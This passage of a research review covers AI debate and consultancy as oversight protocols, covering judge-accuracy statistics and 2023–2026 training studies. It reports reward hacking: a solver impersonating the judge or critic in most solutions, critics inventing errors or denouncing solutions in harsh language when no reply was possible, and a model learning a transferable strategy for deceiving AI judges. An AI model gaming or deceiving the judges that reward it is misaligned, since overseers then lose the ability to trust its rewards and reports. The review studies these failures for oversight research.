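When a judge is nearly perfect, a small experiment can detect harm but not benefit. A judge that answers 96% of 128 questions correctly makes five mistakes. Even if debate corrected all five and introduced no new ones, an exact test would give p = 0.06. But if debate corrected none and turned six of the 123 right answers wrong, the result would be significant. Debate can therefore appear to help on a hard task and not on an easy one only because the judge made too few mistakes on the easy task for a gain to be detectable.

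Wrong labels weaken a measured effect without reversing it, provided the errors are unrelated to the judge's verdicts. If a share *m* of two-option questions has the wrong answer marked as correct, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*m*. With 5% of the labels wrong, a true gain of 10 points appears as 9.

Labels that reflect a common misconception distort the results more. An unaided judge with the same misconception is scored as correct, and if a debate then corrects the judge, the experiment records an error. Suppose the label and the unaided judge are wrong in the same way on 40 of 1,000 questions, and debate corrects the judge on half of them. Debate's measured accuracy drops by 2 percentage points, enough to cancel a small real gain.

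Some labels are debatable but not plainly wrong. Kenton and colleagues left business ethics out of MMLU because its questions lacked clearly right answers, but they kept TruthfulQA, where ambiguous questions accounted for half of the judge's errors they examined. Debate gives one side a reason to find the alternative reading, so ambiguous questions may reduce accuracy more under debate than under direct answering.

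### What swapping the answers can't fix

Most of these experiments vary the order of the answers, so a judge's preference for one position can't favour the right answer on average. Kenton and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues always put the right answer first in the runs that used a single order, so a judge that preferred the first position would have looked more accurate than it was.

Balancing the order doesn't restore the accuracy that this preference costs. If position alone decides a share *s* of the verdicts, half of them are right by chance, and a judge that would otherwise have accuracy *a* scores

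a(1 − s) + s/2

A judge that would otherwise be 84% accurate drops to about 81% if position decides 10% of its verdicts. Position swayed the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study most in debates, so part of the loss on closed questions may come from how judges read a transcript and have little to do with the arguments in it.

### The reversals in order of firmness

The table runs from the firmest change to the weakest. It includes vanished advantages, because papers and summaries often present them as reversals.

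| Reported change | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When the judge is as capable as the debaters, debate beats direct answering on hidden passages and loses to it on closed questions | Kenton and colleagues found both effects with Gemini Pro 1.5, and Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4 models | Few hidden-passage datasets, and no capability gap on the closed questions |
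| Debate beats assigned consultancy, but open consultancy beats open debate on hidden passages | Judges mostly accept the consultant's answer, and the adviser was right 88% of the time when it chose | The order depends on how accurate the adviser is |
| On code, debate beats consultancy with one pairing of models and not with another | A difference of 12.6 points, or 8.9 with a simpler prompt, both beyond the margin of error | A vanished advantage, and only three pairings on code |
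| Debate helps GPT-5.2 and harms Claude Sonnet 4 on the same claims | A difference of 11.9 points (6 to 18) | Claude's own loss misses the threshold after correction |
| In mathematics, full debate beats showing the judge only the solution with one Qwen pairing and does worse with another | A gain and a loss of about 5 points each | Each effect barely exceeds the margins on similar code problems |
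| Debate helps people and harms Claude Sonnet 4 | A difference of 22.6 points (12 to 33) | Different starting accuracy explains more than half of it |
| Debate's lead over consultancy disappears when GPT-4 replaces human debaters | A difference of 12 points (−4 to 28) | The interval includes zero |
| On closed questions, debate helps GPT-3.5 but not Gemini Pro 1.0 | p-values of 0.037 and 0.1 | The gain doesn't survive correction, and the p-values don't show that the judges differ |
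| Debate's effect is different on images | One non-significant result | One dataset, one judge and 128 questions |

The contrast between people and Claude ranks below several smaller differences because the reported reversal is about kinds of judge, not about starting accuracy.

The change at the top of the table is firm but narrow. The evidence is less settled for a judge weaker than its advisers, which is the case that matters more for oversight. If debate gave GPT-3.5 about 4 points on closed questions, it would have to give more than about 10 on hidden passages to establish that the advantage shrank. The results on QuALITY make a gain of that size plausible, but the separate p-values can't confirm it.

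Elasky et al. and Carro et al. released their data, so anyone can rerun their comparisons question by question without new debates, and account for repeated topics or answer orders. Kenton et al. published example transcripts but did not release their code with the paper, so a similar check on the nine tasks would need their help or a new experiment.

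## Whether judging accuracy predicts value in training (2023–2026)

Nearly all the comparisons so far score a protocol by how often the judge reaches the right verdict. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the model changes to earn more of it. A protocol is worth training with if it improves the model's answers, and two protocols with the same judging accuracy can differ in how much they improve those answers.

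### Why equal accuracy can produce different models

Suppose a model solves 80% of its problems. Under one protocol, the judge approves 95% of the model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Under another, it approves 90% and 20%. The judge is 88% accurate under both protocols, but the gap between its approval rates is 55 points under the first and 70 under the second, so the second creates a stronger incentive for the model to improve.

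Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed their score difference to measure this kind of incentive. They calculate it by prompting current models to argue for true and false answers. It can therefore detect only the weaknesses in the judge that these models exploit when prompted, and training may expose others.

An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 99 of every 100 answers are honest attempts, and 70% of those are right. The judge approves 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so honest attempts get an average reward of 0.725. The remaining answer is wrong but uses a trick that the judge always approves. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

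| Rounds of training | Answers with the trick | Average reward | Judge accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.73 | 90% | 69% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.78 | 72% | 56% |
| 15 | 56% | 0.88 | 40% | 31% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.96 | 12% | 10% |

Before training, the trick lowers the judge's accuracy by less than one point, which is too little for an ordinary test to detect. After 20 rounds, the model uses almost nothing else. The example leaves out that real models also get better at solving the problems, but researchers do recognise reward hacking by this pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy.

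Rejecting right answers usually does less damage than accepting wrong ones, because right answers still earn more reward on average. The damage becomes serious when the judge rejects almost everything, because all answers then earn nearly the same reward.

### Training debaters on hidden passages

In 2023, Anthropic described an early attempt to train debaters. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's and was rewarded according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The debaters became more persuasive with training.

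The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. The researchers were also training the judge, using other questions with known answers. They averaged each accuracy over debaters of many strengths, so the rise mainly shows that the judge improved. They found no strong link between the debaters' persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the gain did not come from getting better at guessing answers without the arguments.

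In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Michael and two co-authors trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate before a judge that stayed fixed. The model wrote two drafts of each speech and learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in its side. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% for the first version to 67% for the last, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 0.000001). The test used only 433 questions, too few for a 4-point rise to reach that p-value with one verdict per question, so the calculation probably pools repeated verdicts on the same questions. The gain is less certain for new questions than the p-value suggests.

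Training made consultants more persuasive as well. The judge sided with the first version of the consultant 36% of the time and with the last about half the time, but the judge's accuracy did not detectably change.

The same study shows that two protocols can give similar judging accuracy but train models to behave differently. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge scored 77% with debate, 75% with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue separately, and 68% with a single consultant. The debaters learned to quote 96% more of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. In a consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first.

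The consultants' training also transferred less well to a new judge. When the researchers substituted GPT-4o, which neither group had trained against, the correlation between win rates with the original judge and with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned one judge's preferences, although nobody trained consultants specifically for the double format.

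These debaters and consultants defended assigned answers, half of which were wrong. Training could therefore make them better at arguing, but the study could not show whether it made a model's own answers more accurate. Testing that requires letting the model choose its answer, as several experiments did in 2026.

### Choosing the answers that the judge likes best

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by selecting among models' answers without updating the models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, with its private reasoning turned off. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every exchange.

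The team could then calculate what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom in a pool of *N*, its chance of selection is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being drawn when *n* = 1 and an 18% chance when *n* = 10. Raising *n* therefore puts more pressure on the judge, much as further training would. The team could apply the same pressure to the critic by selecting the critiques that lowered the score most.

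On ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting for the judge's approval without a critic raised approval but lowered the share of correct programs. Adding a critic made selection improve accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved it further. On ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal proofs in Lean, a critic improved accuracy but a rebuttal then lowered it, and letting the proposer think for longer worked better than either.

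Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference on average. Most of the benefit came from having a critic at all. But the main experiment used only 28 questions, and the estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger, so a better critic might still help modestly.

One of the programming problems shows how a critique can change the reward. The program has to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on the arms of a star, starting at the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. In a weak critique, the formula seemed to fit several small cases, and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. A stronger critique claimed that for two arms with one point each, the right answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the score fell to zero.

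The formula is wrong for that case, but the critique is wrong too. The true average is 5 steps, because it takes one step to reach the first point and an average of four more to reach the second. The judge gave the proposer the right reward even though it had apparently missed an error in the argument. As Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge's signal only has to be informative on average, and the proposer's accuracy can improve even if the judge's does not.

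Selection is an imperfect stand-in for training. It can only choose among answers the model already produces, and it handles each question separately, whereas a trained model can learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others.

### Reinforcement learning with a fixed judge

Two years after the nine-task study, the same group at Google DeepMind trained a model under debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used competition mathematics, with everything visible to the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. The solver was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook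 it.

The solver wrote a solution, and in debate a second copy of the same model then criticised it. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts that approved the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 minus that share. With six approvals, the solver would get 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the official answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

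They defined reward hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of right answers that the judge approved and rejected, and *c* and *d* are the same for wrong answers, the correlation is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

The correlation is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented example of the trick, it falls from 0.75 to about 0 over 20 rounds.

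Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily, and the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then dropped. By 30% of the way through training, the solver was inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

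| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

With training on the judge alone as the floor and training on verified answers as the ceiling, debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45% of the gap

Based on the published intervals, the gain of 2.1 points has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and the share of the gap recovered could be anywhere from about 17% to 74%. Even that range is too narrow, because Kenton and colleagues treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge understates the uncertainty, and they made only one run with verified answers.

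They consider the stability more important than the higher peak. A developer without official answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that declines afterwards will probably end up below its best score.

Some of the stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. A single-player run slowed by the same amount would show how much of the difference came from the critic.

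### The limit on the critic

Debate worked in these runs only when the critic's critiques were limited in length. Kenton and colleagues set the limit at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the critic's reward for exceeding it. The critic could still reason privately at any length. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper.

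That collapse shows how wrong rejections can harm training. When the critic wins almost every time, right and wrong solutions both earn close to nothing, so the solver has little to learn from. The researchers think players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Even with the word limit, the critic did not become honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, whatever the prompt, because its reward depended on the solution being rejected. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over wording and resorted to bold type. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic in principle, because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. But they worry that the word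 limit may also keep the critic from raising some substantive objections, so the judge could miss subtle flaws.

The researchers also tested whether the critic could learn to help. It learned to classify solutions correctly when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could often identify the correct solutions but struggled to convince a noisy or stubborn judge.

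### When the judge gets worse and the solver doesn't

Two further experiments in the same paper address whether judging accuracy predicts the result of training. In the first, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge's correlation with the truth then stayed steadier when debate included a rebuttal from the solver than when it did not, and both forms of debate did better than no debate. The rebuttal had not helped with the original judge.

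Even with the rebuttal, the weakened judge correlated less with the truth than the original judge did. But its correlation declined at a similar rate, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had under the original judge without a rebuttal. The researchers suggest that how fast the judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, which is all that a test before training measures.

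In the second experiment, both players had instructions to mislead the weakened judge. The solver soon ignored them, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge often believed it. The judge performed worse than in debates without these instructions, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same.

### Two experiments with opposite emphases

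Another team, from the MATS research programme, ran a similar experiment on easier competition problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's accuracy rose under every form of training. With this judge, accuracy after debate training fell between the results of training on the judge's approval alone and training on verified answers. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the methods gave similar results.

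But the critic learned to exploit the judge by condemning nearly every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and its agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 steps.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task's difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATS team's problems and recognise most wrong solutions, so it had little left to learn except persuasion. They think this led the MATS team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The Gemini model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

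This is plausible, but the experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much. Llama 3.1 8B is a weaker judge, and the MATS critic had no short word limit enforced by a penalty. Without such a limit, the Gemini critic also came to dominate the game. Speaking last can't explain the difference on its own, because the Gemini critic also spoke last in the main debate format, though it had only one turn.

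The two teams also saw different kinds of error. The MATS critic made the judge reject right answers, and the solver kept improving. In the Gemini runs without a critic, the solver made the judge accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell. This would be consistent with wrong approvals doing more harm than wrong rejections, but the MATS results come from one random seed and a short run. Longer training might have led to a collapse like the one an unrestricted critic caused in the Gemini experiments.

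The 2026 results also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimising the critic, while Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that training against a fixed critic was no better than training without one. Both could be right, because a fixed critic may be enough when the proposer only selects among existing answers, but a solver that trains for long enough can learn what that critic misses. Carro and colleagues' October 2026 review of this work still describes exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

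### Judges that score alike but train different models

The best evidence that a static test can mislead comes from a study that did not use debate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to imitate a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, whose scores they treated as correct. Some of the small judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. After this training, the two kinds agreed with the large judge to a fairly similar degree on a test set of 738 examples.

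The researchers then used the small judges to train other models. Models trained under the immediate judges earned rising rewards from those judges, but their scores from the large judge eventually fell. Models trained under the reasoning judges earned very high scores from the large judge as well. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned did better on this measure than a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not.

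However, when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the high scores came from a strategy for deceiving judges. The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Using it, Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judged by GPT-4.1, and ranked above much more capable models.

So the test did not predict which judges would resist exploitation, and the large judge did not detect that a model was exploiting it. The second failure also matters for debate research. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge in place of official answers when they extend their work to tasks that have none. A solver that learned to deceive the training judge might also deceive the stronger one, and the researchers would then mistake the deception for an improvement.

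### No direct test of the ranking

No study has ranked a set of protocols by judging accuracy, trained a model under each, and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. The self-play study followed debate and consultancy through training, but measured how accurate the judge was, not how accurate the model's own answers were. Arcadia Alignment measured the accuracy of the proposer's answers but didn't train any models. Guan and Hou trained models under prover–estimator debate, but the models learned too little for a comparison.

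The Gemini experiment comes closest to testing whether judging accuracy predicts value in training, because Kenton and colleagues tracked both the judge's correlation with the truth and the solver's accuracy from the start of training. But they did not separately test which protocol was ahead before training began, and their later measurements cannot replace a static ranking because by then each judge was assessing answers from a different model. Even with such a ranking, a few protocols on one kind of mathematics could not establish a general relationship.

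The static results on similar problems do not settle the question either. In mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found a gain from debate with one pairing of models and a loss with another. But they let the critic agree and did not use Gemini, so the gain from training in the Gemini experiment neither confirms nor contradicts their results. A direct test would use the same solver, critic and judge throughout. It would measure the judge's accuracy under direct assessment, open consultancy and several forms of debate, then train under each with equal learning rates and several random seeds. It would need official answers to measure the result, but could keep them out of the reward, as the Gemini experiment did.
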